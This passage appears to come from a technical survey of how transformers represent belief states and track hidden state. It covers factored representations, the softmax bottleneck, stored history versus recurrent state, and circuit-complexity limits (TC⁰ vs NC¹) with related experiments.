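Counting bits gives a much weaker requirement than counting dimensions. A stream of 64 numbers with 16 bits each can take 2¹⁰²⁴ values, more than enough to label a million states. The dimension requirement applies only if the belief has to stay in linear form. Attention, the MLP and the unembedding all begin by multiplying the stream by a matrix, so linear information is easier for them to use. This is a reason to expect linear storage, but it doesn't prove that the network needs it.

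### Storing the parts of a state separately

Many sources consist of several parts that change in parallel. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton et al., 2026) compares two ways to represent a belief about such a source. A joint representation tracks the probability of every combination of the parts' states. A factored representation tracks the belief about each part separately, in directions at right angles to those for the other parts. With N parts of m states each, the joint representation needs mᴺ − 1 dimensions and the factored one needs N(m − 1).

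| Number of three-state parts | Joint dimensions | Factored dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 242 | 10 |
| 10 | 59,048 | 20 |

Suppose a source has two parts with two states each, and an observer gives the first part a 90% chance of being in state 1 and the second part an 80% chance. If the parts are independent, the four combinations have probabilities of 0.72, 0.18, 0.08 and 0.02. The first two add up to 0.9, and the first and third add up to 0.8. A linear map can therefore turn the joint belief (the four probabilities) into the factored one (the separate probabilities for each part). The reverse requires multiplication, so a linear probe for the joint belief can fail on a network that has all the information in factored form.

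The factored form loses information when the parts are correlated. If the observer knows that both parts are in the same state but not which state, the joint probabilities are 0.5, 0, 0 and 0.5. Each part on its own has even odds, as it would if the observer knew nothing. The factored belief has lost one bit, the fact that the parts match.

Factoring is lossless if the parts are conditionally independent given the tokens. In terms of the update rule, this means that each token's transition matrix is a product with one factor for each part:

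Tₓ(i₁, …, i_N → j₁, …, j_N) = Tₓ,₁(i₁ → j₁) · … · Tₓ,_N(i_N → j_N)

If the belief before the token is also a product of separate beliefs, multiplying it by this matrix gives another product. Each part then has its own update rule,

bₙ′ = bₙTₓ,ₙ / sum(bₙTₓ,ₙ)

and the observer never needs the joint probabilities.

The parts can be conditionally independent even if one part's moves depend on the symbol another has just emitted, as long as the token reveals that symbol. The condition fails if the token reveals only a relation between the parts. For example, if two coins are hidden and the token shows only whether they match, the observer's beliefs about them become correlated. The starting belief also matters, because the long-run probabilities of parts that influence one another may not form a product. Even then, conditionally independent updates generally bring the belief closer to a product.

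Factoring greatly reduces the number of dimensions needed to represent a chess position. The moves determine the contents of every square, so representing the squares separately loses no information. Each square has 13 possible contents, counting empty, so a factored representation needs 64 × 12 = 768 dimensions, plus a few for facts such as castling rights. A joint representation would need about one dimension for every possible position. With either representation, the network still has to combine information about different squares to update the position, because the result of a move depends on which piece is on its starting square.

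### A network trained on five parts

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues tested whether networks learn joint or factored beliefs by combining three Mess3 sources with two copies of Bloch Walk, a four-symbol source whose beliefs also have two coordinates. Each of the five sources emitted a symbol at every step, and each of the 432 possible combinations had its own token, so nothing in a token showed that it had five components. The joint beliefs vary in 242 dimensions and the factored ones in 10.

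The main network had four layers and a width of 120, and it read sequences of eight tokens. A linear probe recovered the beliefs about all five parts. The researchers measured the number of dimensions in use by counting the principal components needed to account for 95% of the variation in the stream after the last layer. This number was about 100 before training, fell below ten early in training, and then settled at 11. A joint representation would have needed 135 dimensions.

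A network of width 120 had no room for those 135 dimensions, so this run can't show whether a network with enough room would still learn the factored form. Wider networks, up to width 480, had room for the full joint representation, and their activations still matched the factored prediction. Longer sequences, of 33 and 101 tokens, made no meaningful difference.

The researchers also checked whether the parts had separate directions by varying the symbols of one part at a time while keeping the other four fixed. The individual parts needed 14 dimensions in total, while the combined data needed 12, so the directions overlapped slightly. Another network, trained on a chain in which each part's behaviour depended on the symbols of the parts before it, settled at 10 dimensions.

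### The output layer's own limit

The output layer also limits what a stream of a given width can predict. The unembedding gives each token x the score uₓ · a + cₓ, where a is the final vector and uₓ and cₓ are fixed. The difference between two tokens' scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. As the context changes, these log-ratios can vary in at most as many dimensions as the stream has, a limit called the softmax bottleneck. In a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, for example, the 49,999 log-ratios relative to one chosen token can vary in only 4,096 dimensions. If a source's true log-ratios vary in more dimensions than this, the model can't predict the source exactly, however many layers it has. Nobody knows the true probabilities of English, so we can't easily tell how much loss this limit causes on English text.

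The output can need more dimensions than the belief. Take a source with two hidden states, where b is the probability of the first, and suppose that the next token is A with probability 0.1 + 0.7b, B with probability 0.1, and C with probability 0.8 − 0.7b. One number determines the belief, and as b changes the probabilities move along a straight line. The log-ratios follow a curve:

| b | ln(A/B) | ln(C/B) |
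|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.08 |
| 1/2 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 2.08 | 0 |

No straight line passes through these three points, so a one-dimensional stream can't produce all three predictions exactly. The unembedding needs two dimensions here, although one is enough to represent the belief.

Independent parts have the opposite effect, because their probabilities multiply and so their logarithms add. In the five-part experiment, the network can build the scores of all 432 tokens by adding scores for 17 individual symbols, three for each Mess3 source and four for each Bloch Walk. Adding a constant to all the scores of one part doesn't change the predicted probabilities, so each part needs one fewer dimension than it has symbols, for a total of 12.

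The 11 dimensions measured after the last layer are therefore about what one would expect if the stream contained only the scores for the next token. As Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues note, each part's belief and its next-symbol probabilities determine each other in these sources, so the experiment can't distinguish beliefs from forecasts. The token embeddings are harder to explain by next-token scores alone. The embedding matrix had only about 12 directions of significant size, and these grouped the tokens by the symbols of individual parts. The network had separated the parts before its first layer, where the unembedding sets no direct requirement. A stronger test would be to count the dimensions in the middle layers on a source like RRXOR, whose beliefs contain more information than the next-symbol forecast.

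### Noise and recurrent networks

If networks factor only because doing so doesn't raise the loss, they should stop when it does. The researchers tested this by replacing each token with a random one with probability ε. An observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, so its beliefs about the parts become correlated. For example, evidence that a token was random weakens what the observer inferred from it about all five parts at once.

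At every noise level up to ε = 0.5, the networks collapsed to about 10 dimensions within the first few hundred training steps. With noise up to ε = 0.05, they stayed close to that number. At higher levels they later expanded, but even the noisiest case remained closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues conclude that transformers have an inductive bias towards factoring, meaning that they tend to favour factored solutions even when others would predict better.

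The early collapse supports this, at least as a description of the order in which networks learn. The later expansion is harder to interpret. With noise, a token's probability is no longer a product of symbol probabilities, so the scores are not simple sums and the unembedding needs more dimensions for exact predictions. The networks might have expanded to make these predictions, to represent correlations between the parts, or both.

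The tendency isn't specific to transformers. The researchers repeated the experiment without noise on plain recurrent networks and LSTMs, and linear maps recovered all five parts from every network. A plain recurrent network of width 32 needed about 10 dimensions for 95% of the variation, and one of width 64 needed about 16. Neither was wide enough for the joint representation. A network of width 256 was, but it too stayed closer to the factored prediction. LSTMs spread their activity over more dimensions, even at width 32.

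All these networks learned from the same data by gradient descent on next-token loss. This shared training is a more likely cause of factoring than attention or the causal mask. The transformers did concentrate their activity in fewer dimensions than the wider recurrent networks, but the researchers leave open whether the architecture or the course of training explains this.

### Few dimensions, infinitely many states

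Factoring reduces the number of dimensions needed when a source has separate parts. For some sources without separate parts, the number of hidden states is the wrong measure of how many dimensions are needed. Riechers and colleagues use generalised generators, which keep the matrices and update rule of an HMM but allow entries that aren't probabilities. An entry may be negative, provided that every sequence of tokens still gets a valid probability. The belief becomes a list of coordinates that determines the probability of every possible future, and it no longer has to give the probabilities of hidden states.

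Bloch Walk is an example with the tokens 0, 1, 2 and 3. Its belief is a point (u, v) in a disk of radius 1, starting at the centre. With the settings from the five-part experiment, the chances of the four tokens are 0.25 + 0.15v, 0.25 − 0.15v, 0.25 + 0.15u and 0.25 − 0.15u. When a 0 arrives, the update is

u′ = −0.2u / P and v′ = (0.15 + 0.25v) / P, where P = 0.25 + 0.15v

For a 2, u and v swap roles, and for a 1 or a 3 the sign of 0.15 changes.

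| Tokens seen | u | v | Chance of 0 | Chance of 1 | Chance of 2 | Chance of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 34% | 16% | 25% | 25% |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0.88 | 38% | 12% | 25% | 25% |
| 0, 2 | 0.60 | −0.48 | 18% | 32% | 34% | 16% |

In Bloch Walk, seeing a 0 makes another 0 more likely, but seeing a 0 and then a 2 makes a 0 less likely than it was at the start. Two numbers are enough to track these probabilities, yet no HMM with finitely many states generates the same sequences. Beliefs about the hidden state of a finite HMM are mixtures of finitely many states of certainty, so they lie within a shape with finitely many corners. The beliefs for Bloch Walk lie within a disk, and each of the infinitely many points on its edge is a separate state of certainty.

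Riechers and colleagues call the representation quantum because the same equations describe measurements on a single qubit, the basic unit of quantum memory. The network itself does ordinary, non-quantum arithmetic. Their other source without a finite HMM, the Moon process, has a three-dimensional generalised generator but no finite-dimensional quantum one. Simplex presented the experiments on these two sources as generalising its initial findings, which had implied that activations should lie in a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent).

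The near-perfect match between recovered and true beliefs developed during training. On Bloch Walk, the probe's error fell by more than 80% in the first 20 to 40 epochs, while the fit to a three-token approximation stayed poor. The researchers chose this approximation because its 4³ = 64 states match the networks' width, so a lack of dimensions doesn't explain why the networks failed to learn it. *What Arranges Features in Activation Space?* reports the same pattern for transformers, LSTMs, GRUs and plain recurrent networks.

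These results show that the compact coordinates are present, but not that the networks use only that many dimensions. Also, a classical HMM needs infinitely many states only to generate Bloch Walk exactly. A large finite HMM might imitate it to within a network's rounding error, though it would need many more dimensions than two.

Compact quantum models save dimensions only if the quantum system is small or consists of parts that the network can track separately. A quantum system with d levels needs up to d² − 1 coordinates, and each additional qubit doubles d. Ten qubits can require 4¹⁰ − 1 coordinates, more than a million.

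### Stored history grows with the text

The remaining assumption, that each position holds the entire belief, is the least suited to transformers. For example, a source might emit 20 random bits, repeat them in the same order, and then start again with new bits. Halfway through a cycle there are 2²⁰ possible strings to repeat, so the joint belief needs more than a million dimensions. The factored belief needs 20, one for each bit. A transformer that can identify where the cycle starts needs even fewer, because a head can attend to the token 20 positions back and copy it. Each position then needs only one bit of content and a few dimensions to encode its place in the cycle.

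This network can get arbitrarily close to the minimal loss, although no position contains all 20 bits in any layer. Shai and colleagues hypothesised in 2024 that the whole belief must be present across the layers at each position. The copying source shows that good prediction doesn't require this, though training may tend to produce it.

The network can do this because the keys and values of earlier tokens store history outside the current position. In a standard transformer with 12 layers and a width of 768, the keys and values are 2 × 12 × 768 = 18,432 numbers per token, or about 75 million after 4,096 tokens. The residual stream at the latest position still has only 768 numbers in each layer. A recurrent network with a state of fixed size must store everything it retains from the text in that state, however long the text becomes.

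Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025), in *L²M*, relate this difference to the statistics of language. They divide a text of L tokens in half and consider the mutual information I between the halves, which is a finite-length version of the excess entropy. They prove that a model can capture this information only if

I ≤ C · (size of the stored history) + log M

where M is the number of possible tokens and C is a constant that depends on numerical precision. For a recurrent network, the stored history is its state. For a transformer, it is the keys and values of all earlier tokens.

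To estimate I, Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues used Llama 3.1 405B and measured how much the first half of a text improved the model's predictions of the second half. On books published before 1919 and on Wikipedia, the estimated I grew roughly as a power of L over thousands of tokens. Earlier estimates of the exponent ranged from about 0.5 to 0.95. A language model only approximates the true probabilities of text, and the researchers think their estimates of the exponent are probably too low.

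Measuring correlations between pairs of tokens wouldn't reveal this growth. In text, these correlations weaken with distance even as the halves share more information. If a text instead repeats one randomly chosen token forever, every pair of tokens is perfectly correlated, but the halves share only the identity of that token.

If the mutual information between two halves of a text keeps growing with the text's length, no HMM with a fixed number of states can generate natural language. The information that the past gives about the future has to pass through the hidden state, so in bits it can't exceed the base-2 logarithm of the number of states. If two halves of a text share 100 bits, the generator needs at least 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰, and no residual stream could have one dimension for each. A network that models such text well must compress its belief about the hidden state, factor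 it, or leave much of the information in its stored history.

A transformer's stored history grows in proportion to L, so a transformer with a fixed number of parameters meets the condition at any length, while a recurrent network has to become larger as L increases. Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues compared GPT-2 transformers with Mamba, a recurrent design with a fixed-size state. On synthetic data whose shared information grew as a power of length, GPT-2's error stayed steady up to 4,096 tokens, while small Mamba models did worse on longer sequences. On the old books, GPT-2 with 125 million parameters and Mamba with 130 million did about equally well early in a text, but GPT-2 did better later on.

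The capacity limit probably doesn't explain the difference on books. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, each token contains at most 16 bits, so 2,048 tokens contain at most about 32,000 bits. A state of 10,000 16-bit numbers could hold five times as much, and Mamba's state is much larger. Mamba more likely fell behind because it must select which information to store before processing the later tokens that depend on it, and must then retrieve that information from a compressed state. The theorem's limit would be the main constraint only for much longer texts.

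### How much one position can retrieve

A growing history helps only if the latest position can read the relevant parts of it. In *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023) measure how much width this requires with a task called sparse averaging. Each position has a data vector and a list of q positions anywhere in the input, and the network must output the average of the data at those positions. A single attention head can approximate this average to a given precision if and only if its dimension is at least on the order of q. A recurrent network needs a state of at least about N bits for an input of length N. Attention therefore doesn't have to store the entire input in one vector, but it needs more width to select more items at once.

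Selecting combinations is harder. Sanford and colleagues show that one head of modest width can determine whether the current token and some other token add up to a multiple of a given number. To do the same for triples, a single attention layer needs a number of heads or dimensions that grows as a power of N. They conjecture that deeper transformers also have to grow with N to handle triples.

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, apply similar reasoning to questions such as "What is the profession of John's mother?" The prompt lists the mother of each of n people and then the professions of n people. They prove that one attention layer can't answer all such questions correctly if

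H · (d + 1) · p < n · log₂ n

where H is the number of heads, d the dimension of each head's output and p the number of bits of precision.

The proof treats the layer as communication between parts of the prompt and counts the bits that can reach the answering position. That position starts with only the name John. From the part of the prompt that lists professions, each head can send it d + 1 numbers, which are the d entries of a weighted sum of value vectors and the total of the weights. At p bits per number, H heads can send at most H(d + 1)p bits. The layer computes these sums before the identity of John's mother reaches the answering position, so they would have to describe the entire list of professions. With n professions there are nⁿ possible lists, and telling them apart takes n · log₂ n bits. If fewer bits arrive, at least two lists give the answering position the same input, and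 its answer must be wrong for one of them.

This bound applies to prompts of realistic size, unlike the multi-layer bound of Chen, Peng and Wu. With 32 heads of 64 dimensions and 16-bit numbers, the left side is 33,280 bits, and the theorem starts to apply at about 2,900 people. For 5,800 people, it guarantees an error rate of at least 18% over random lists and questions. The threshold grows roughly in proportion to the layer's width. *Transformers on Markov Data* (2024) uses the same kind of argument to show that one-layer transformers with few heads and small embeddings are limited in what they can do on Markov sources, where the next token depends on a fixed number of recent tokens.

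These bounds concern how much information a position can fetch in one step, and adding a layer can be an alternative to widening the residual stream. If each fact occupies one position, a model with two layers can easily answer the question about John's mother, because the first layer can find her name and the second can look up her profession. For the chains of lookups that Chen, Peng and Wu analysed, one extra layer also removes the need for a width that grows as a power of the prompt length.

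## What a fixed number of layers can compute about a changing state

How many changes of state a model can track with a fixed number of layers depends on how the changes combine. The question about John's mother needs only two lookups. But when a source's hidden state changes with every token, each new state depends on the one before, so every token seems to require another lookup, and therefore another layer. If it does, a model with 32 layers could track only about 32 changes.

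### The argument that layers run out

Mozer and colleagues write the source's rule as

sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ)

where sₜ is the state after token t and xₜ is that token. To apply the rule at position t, a network needs the previous state, which position t can read only in a layer above the one where position t − 1 computed it. Each new state therefore appears at least one layer above the last. A network with L layers can fit only about L updates into such a chain.

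This argument correctly describes how information moves through a transformer, but it assumes that a network must have the previous state before it can compute the next one, which isn't always true. Each running total, for example, is the previous total plus a new number, yet one attention head can add up all the numbers at once. Mozer and colleagues accept this and direct their argument at updates that depend on the previous state in an arbitrary way. But even for these updates, the number of layers doesn't have to grow in proportion to the number of updates.

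### Combining updates in pairs

Suppose a ball is under one of three cups in places 1, 2 and 3. The token L swaps the cups in places 1 and 2, and the token R swaps those in places 2 and 3. We can find the ball by following it through every swap, or we can work out the combined effect of several swaps before knowing where the ball is. L followed by R takes a ball from place 1 to place 3, from 2 to 1 and from 3 to 2, which we can write as 312 by listing the destinations in order. The lists for any two neighbouring groups of swaps combine into one in the same way, and the grouping doesn't affect the result as long as the order stays the same.

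The table applies this to eight tokens. In round 1, each position combines the list one place to its left with its own. In round 2 it uses the list two places to its left, and in round 3 the list four places to its left. A position with nothing that far to its left keeps its own list unchanged.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | L | R | L | R | L | L | R | L |
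| Effect of the token | 213 | 132 | 213 | 132 | 213 | 213 | 132 | 213 |
| After round 1 | 213 | 312 | 231 | 312 | 231 | 123 | 312 | 231 |
| After round 2 | 213 | 312 | 321 | 231 | 312 | 312 | 123 | 231 |
| After round 3 | 213 | 312 | 321 | 231 | 132 | 231 | 321 | 312 |

The list at position 8 covers two tokens after round 1, four after round 2 and all eight after round 3. In round 3, position 8 combines the effect of the first four tokens (231, from position 4) with the effect of the last four (its own 231). The result is 312, so the ball that started in place 1 is now in place 3. Every other position also has the combined effect of all the tokens up to it, which a model needs if it has to predict the next token at every position.

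In a transformer, an attention head can fetch the earlier list and the MLP can combine it with the position's own list. The causal mask allows this because each position fetches lists only from earlier positions. Each round doubles the number of tokens a list covers, so ten rounds cover 1,024 tokens and twenty cover about a million.

Combining updates saves depth but needs more width. A position that follows the ball stores one place, while a position that combines updates stores a list of destinations, one for each possible starting place, as in the walk through K rooms. With K states there can be Kᴷ such lists, or about 17 million for eight states, so an MLP that looked up every combination in a table would soon be too large. Some sources have enough structure to avoid this. In chess, ignoring special moves such as promotion, the effect of any series of moves is a list of 64 entries, each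 of which gives the square that the present contents came from or records that the square is now empty.

### Shortcuts that need no extra rounds

With three cups, a network can skip the rounds altogether. Give L the number 0 and R the number 2, and count places modulo 3, so that place 3 is the same as 0. A swap with number c then moves a ball from place p to place c − p. R, for example, takes a ball from place 3 to 2 − 0 = 2. A second swap gives c₂ − (c₁ − p), which is c₂ − c₁ + p, and after n swaps

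place = cₙ − cₙ₋₁ + cₙ₋₂ − … ± c₁ ± p (mod 3)

In the eight tokens above, the Rs are at positions 2, 4 and 7. Those at even positions count as positive and the one at position 7 as negative, so the sum is 2 + 2 − 2 = 2. A ball that starts in place 1 ends in place 3, as in the table.

The network therefore only has to count the Rs at odd and even positions, which attention can do in one step, and then find the remainders. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) describes seven layers that compute the remainder of any whole number up to the index of the current position. So a fixed number of layers is enough for the three-cup game, however long it lasts.

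A different shortcut works for sources whose tokens overwrite the state. If some tokens turn a light on and others turn it off, a head can track the light's state by attending only to the latest of these tokens.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a large class of finite-state machines has shortcuts whose depth depends on the machine but not on the length of the input. One can build these machines by combining steps that overwrite the state with permutations that form a solvable group.

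A group of permutations is a set that contains the combination of any two members and the reverse of each member. Whether the group is solvable depends on its commutators. The commutator of two members a and b is the result of performing a, then b, then the reverse of a, then the reverse of b. It leaves everything in place if the order of a and b doesn't matter. The commutators of all pairs, with their combinations, form a new group, whose commutators form another group in the same way, and so on. The original group is solvable if this process eventually leaves only the permutation that moves nothing.

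With three cups, the first round of the test leaves the three rotations 123, 231 and 312. The order in which rotations are applied doesn't matter, so the second round leaves only 123. Four cups also pass the test, but they need a third round. Five cups fail because the first round leaves the 60 even permutations, which are those that can be made with an even number of swaps, and their commutators generate all 60 again.

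### Why five objects are harder than four

Complexity theory gives a reason to think that no fixed-depth shortcut exists for five objects. It compares problems by the circuits that can solve them. A circuit is a network of logic gates, and each input length has its own circuit. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) defines the two relevant classes of problem. In both, the number of gates may grow no faster than some power of the input length.

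- **TC⁰** contains the problems that circuits of some fixed depth can solve. Besides AND, OR and NOT gates, these circuits may use majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. A gate may read any number of inputs.
- **NC¹** contains the problems that circuits can solve with gates that read at most two inputs each, if the depth may grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input length.

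A transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class contained in NC¹. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier proofs of this, which typically assume that the number of bits in each of the network's numbers grows only logarithmically with the text length. An attention head multiplies numbers and adds up a long list of them, and circuits with majority gates can do this in a fixed number of steps for a list of any length. Stacking a fixed number of layers therefore keeps the total circuit depth fixed. Merrill and Sabharwal show that the network stays within TC⁰ even if its width grows as a power of the text length.

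Tracking permutations of five objects is NC¹-complete, which means it is in NC¹ and every other problem in NC¹ reduces to it. The reduction works because sequences of these permutations can simulate logic gates. For example, "x and y" can be computed with the commutator of two permutations a and b, which applies a, then b, then the reverse of a, then the reverse of b. The sequence includes a and its reverse only if x is true, and b and its reverse only if y is true. If either x or y is false, the remaining steps cancel and nothing moves. If both are true, the full commutator remains, and it moves the objects if a and b are suitably chosen. The result can then take the place of a or b in the next gate.

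Each level of gates makes the sequence four times as long, so a circuit of logarithmic depth becomes a sequence whose length is a power of the input length. In a solvable group, commutators of commutators all equal the identity after a fixed number of levels, so the method fails.

If a transformer with a fixed number of layers could track five objects through texts of every length, TC⁰ would contain all of NC¹. Most researchers believe it doesn't, but *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* described this as unproven in January 2026, and Merrill and colleagues also treat it as a conjecture.

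It is risky to rely on such conjectures for long, because two recent results show that widely used or long-standing conjectures in complexity theory can suddenly be refuted or proved. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the exponential-time hypothesis is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how researchers had derived many other hardness results from that hypothesis. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s about the size of algebraic circuits, as Aaronson reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Neither result decides whether TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same.

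A proof that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ would make the limit on transformers unconditional. If they were instead proved equal, the known obstacle would be gone, but that wouldn't show that ordinary transformers can track five objects. Merrill and colleagues cite a theorem that fixed-depth transformers can solve exactly the problems in a standard version of TC⁰ if they receive enough blank padding tokens after the input. These padded transformers could track five objects if that version of TC⁰ also equaled NC¹.

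The limit also applies to hidden Markov models. *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) constructs one in which a hidden element has five possible values and each step applies one of two permutations, chosen at random. One permutation swaps two pairs of values and the other rotates three. A belief about the element has only four coordinates, so a narrow residual stream could hold it. Computing the belief is difficult because no family of TC⁰ circuits can track the element at every sequence length if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

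### How far a given depth reaches

Pairwise combination suggests that depth should grow with the logarithm of the text length, and Merrill and Sabharwal prove that this is enough for every regular language. For strings of length n, their construction uses

4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. It arranges the combinations as a tree. About half of the active positions drop out after each round, and a marker at the end of the string collects the results. Only this marker gets the effect of the whole string, which is enough to decide whether the string belongs to the language. A model that predicts at every position needs the procedure in the table instead.

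The network uses some of its layers to manage the residual stream. Layers can only add to the stream, so to replace an old list with a new one, the network has to compute the negative of the old list and add it along with the new list.

The theorem proves only that log n layers are sufficient, although Mozer and colleagues describe it as proving that they are also necessary. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, the depth must grow with length, but perhaps more slowly than log n. A layer that combined four lists at once, for example, would halve the number of rounds.

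Merrill and Sabharwal also invert the theorem to find how long a string a network with d layers can handle. Their corollary gives a length of 2^((d − 5)/4) + 1, and their introduction gives 107 tokens for 32 layers and 440,000 for 80 layers. These figures assume that a network can perform part of a round. With 32 layers, 27 remain after the five fixed ones, enough for six complete rounds of four layers, which cover 64 tokens. A 33rd layer would allow a seventh round and extend this to 128. With 80 layers, 18 complete rounds cover 262,144 tokens.

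Another theorem in the same paper shows that a network can determine whether a route connects two places on a map if its depth grows with the logarithm of the number of places. For 128 places, 32 layers are enough. The network also needs many blank tokens and some attention heads without a causal mask.

These proofs use an idealised form of attention that puts all its weight on the best-matching positions, and they let precision grow with the length of the text. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, show that ordinary attention with rounded numbers can recognise any regular language if both width and depth grow with the logarithm of the length. They calculate that a common 16-bit number format is precise enough for this on texts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. Rounding can break some earlier constructions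 on short texts even with 32 bits. They warn that their theorem still overestimates what networks learn, because transformers are hard to train on tasks of this kind.

### The permutation experiment

Merrill and Sabharwal tested how depth and width affect the length of sequence a trained network can handle. Each input was a sequence of even permutations of five objects. At every position, the network had to output the combined effect of all the permutations so far, which is one of 60 possibilities. They trained the networks on about 100 million sequences.

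Training on long sequences from the start failed. The researchers suspect that while a network still gets the early positions wrong, the later ones mostly add noise to the training signal. So they began with sequences of two permutations and repeatedly doubled the length. They defined a network's reach n as the last position at which it was right at least 95% of the time on validation sequences, and kept only the best of several runs for each size.

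One set of networks had a width of 512 and between 6 and 24 layers. The other had 6 layers and widths w from 128 to 1,024. The best-fitting lines were

depth = 4.8 · log₂ n − 15.8

n = 7.2 · log₂ w − 41.7

The table gives the reach that these lines imply, rounded to whole tokens.

| Layers | Width | Reach according to the fit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 128 | 9 |
| 6 | 256 | 16 |
| 6 | 512 | 23 |
| 6 | 1,024 | 30 |
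| 12 | 512 | 55 |
| 18 | 512 | 132 |
| 24 | 512 | 313 |

Adding about five layers doubles the reach, while doubling the width adds about seven tokens to it. If the width trend held indefinitely, a 6-layer network would need a width of roughly 700 trillion to match the 24-layer one. That trend is based on only four widths, so the figure illustrates the difference in scale and is not a forecast.

The fits are close, with an R² of 0.93 for depth and 0.98 for width. Merrill and Sabharwal compare the 4.8 layers per doubling with the four in their construction, and conclude that training produced a comparable but slightly less efficient solution. The similarity may be a coincidence, because four layers per round isn't the minimum. A round takes only one layer if the position encoding lets a head find the right neighbour directly and the MLP is wide enough to combine the two lists and erase the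 old one.

With 24 layers, the construction can complete four rounds and cover 16 tokens, while the trained networks of the same depth covered about 313. The trained networks must therefore use their layers more efficiently at least part of the time, for example by combining several permutations at once in the early layers. The experiment measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show which method they used.

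The evidence on width is consistent with the theory but doesn't confirm it. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no width that grows as a power of the text length can make up for fixed depth. The experiment tested only four widths, the largest eight times the smallest, which is too few to tell whether the width needed grows exponentially or as a high power of the length. It also measured only what training finds. A wide network may be able to track longer sequences with different weights, and the need to begin with short sequences shows how much the training procedure matters. Merrill and colleagues also found that a transformer's accuracy on a state-tracking task fell quickly as the number of updates grew, while a recurrent network and a hybrid of the two stayed nearly perfect.

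### Texts of ordinary length

The TC⁰ result applies to texts that grow longer without limit. It doesn't rule out state tracking at any particular length, because some finite network can always do the task up to a fixed maximum length. The depth argument also doesn't show that a 32-layer model fails after 32 updates. With 32 layers, the log-depth construction handles 64 updates, and the line fitted to the trained networks would give about 1,000. But those networks were trained only on this task, with a carefully ordered series of lengths, whereas a language model has to learn state tracking from ordinary text and use the same layers for everything else.

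Many tokens in a text leave the state unchanged, and others restate it. If a story mentions again where the key is, the model can start from that sentence and combine only the changes that follow. The depth it needs then depends on whether the changes permit a shortcut such as counting, and on the longest run of changes between restatements rather than the total number of tokens.

### Approximate beliefs

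A language model doesn't need exact beliefs to predict well, but for random even permutations of five objects, the limits still apply when small errors are allowed. Missing a single permutation leaves all 60 outcomes equally likely.

Getting the right answer on most random sequences is no easier than getting it on every sequence, because any sequence g₁, g₂, …, gₙ can be converted into a random one whose answer reveals the original's. To do this, we draw random even permutations r₁, r₂, …, rₙ and insert rᵢ and then its inverse after each gᵢ, except at the end, where we insert only rₙ. The insertions cancel apart from rₙ. We then merge each gᵢ with the inverse before it, if there is one, and the rᵢ after it. The new sequence is completely random, and applying the inverse of rₙ at the end recovers the original answer. If a network is right on 95% of random sequences, repeating this many times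 with different random permutations and taking a majority vote gives the correct answer for every sequence. TC⁰ circuits can carry out these extra steps, so if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can maintain even 95% accuracy as the sequences grow.

Mess3 is a much easier case. Its exact belief is computed by multiplying one matrix per token, and these matrices can also be combined in pairs. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their theorem covers only matrices from a fixed set, such as matrices of zeros and ones multiplied using logical operations. For matrices of arbitrary fractions, it is unclear whether a transformer of logarithmic depth can multiply them exactly.

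This hardly matters for approximate beliefs, because the influence of earlier tokens fades. Suppose x = 0.05 and α = 0.85, and two observers start out certain of different hidden states and then see the same tokens. A standard bound on products of positive matrices shows that after any 59 tokens, the observers' odds between any two states differ by at most 1%. A predictor that uses only the last 64 tokens is therefore at least that close to the exact belief. Six rounds of pairwise combination cover 64 tokens, so the number of rounds needed doesn't grow with the length of the text. Trained networks can work with even less depth, as Piotrowski and colleagues' one-layer networks with two heads did.

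## Which sources need more layers in practice

Training may not find the weights described in proofs about depth, or it may find different weights that work only on sequences as long as those in the training data. The depth a source needs in practice therefore depends on both how its hidden state changes and what a network can learn from its tokens.

### Six sources and seven depths

In an early systematic test, *On Limitation of Transformer for Learning HMMs*, Hu, Liu and Jin (2024) trained causal transformers with 1 to 7 layers and a width of 512, and a one-layer recurrent network with a width of 64. They trained each network on one of six sources, using 5 million sequences of 120 steps, or 1 million for the two easiest sources.

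| Source | How the hidden state changes | What the network must output |
|---|---|---|
| Random HMM | Five states with random transition and token probabilities | Belief state |
| Linear dynamical system | A point in five dimensions turns about the origin and receives random noise | Next noisy observation of the point |
| Matrix multiplication | Each token turns a five-dimensional vector in its own way | The vector |
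| Deterministic cycles | Each token moves the state one step around its own cycle of five states | The state |
| Stochastic cycles | The same, with a 1% chance of a step backwards | Belief state |
| Rarely revealed cycles | Deterministic cycles, with a token that shows the state about once in 120 steps | The token that shows the state |

For four of the sources, the networks were trained to predict the true states or beliefs, which a language model is never given. They would have learned nothing about the first two cyclic sources from predicting the next token, because every token is equally likely in every state.

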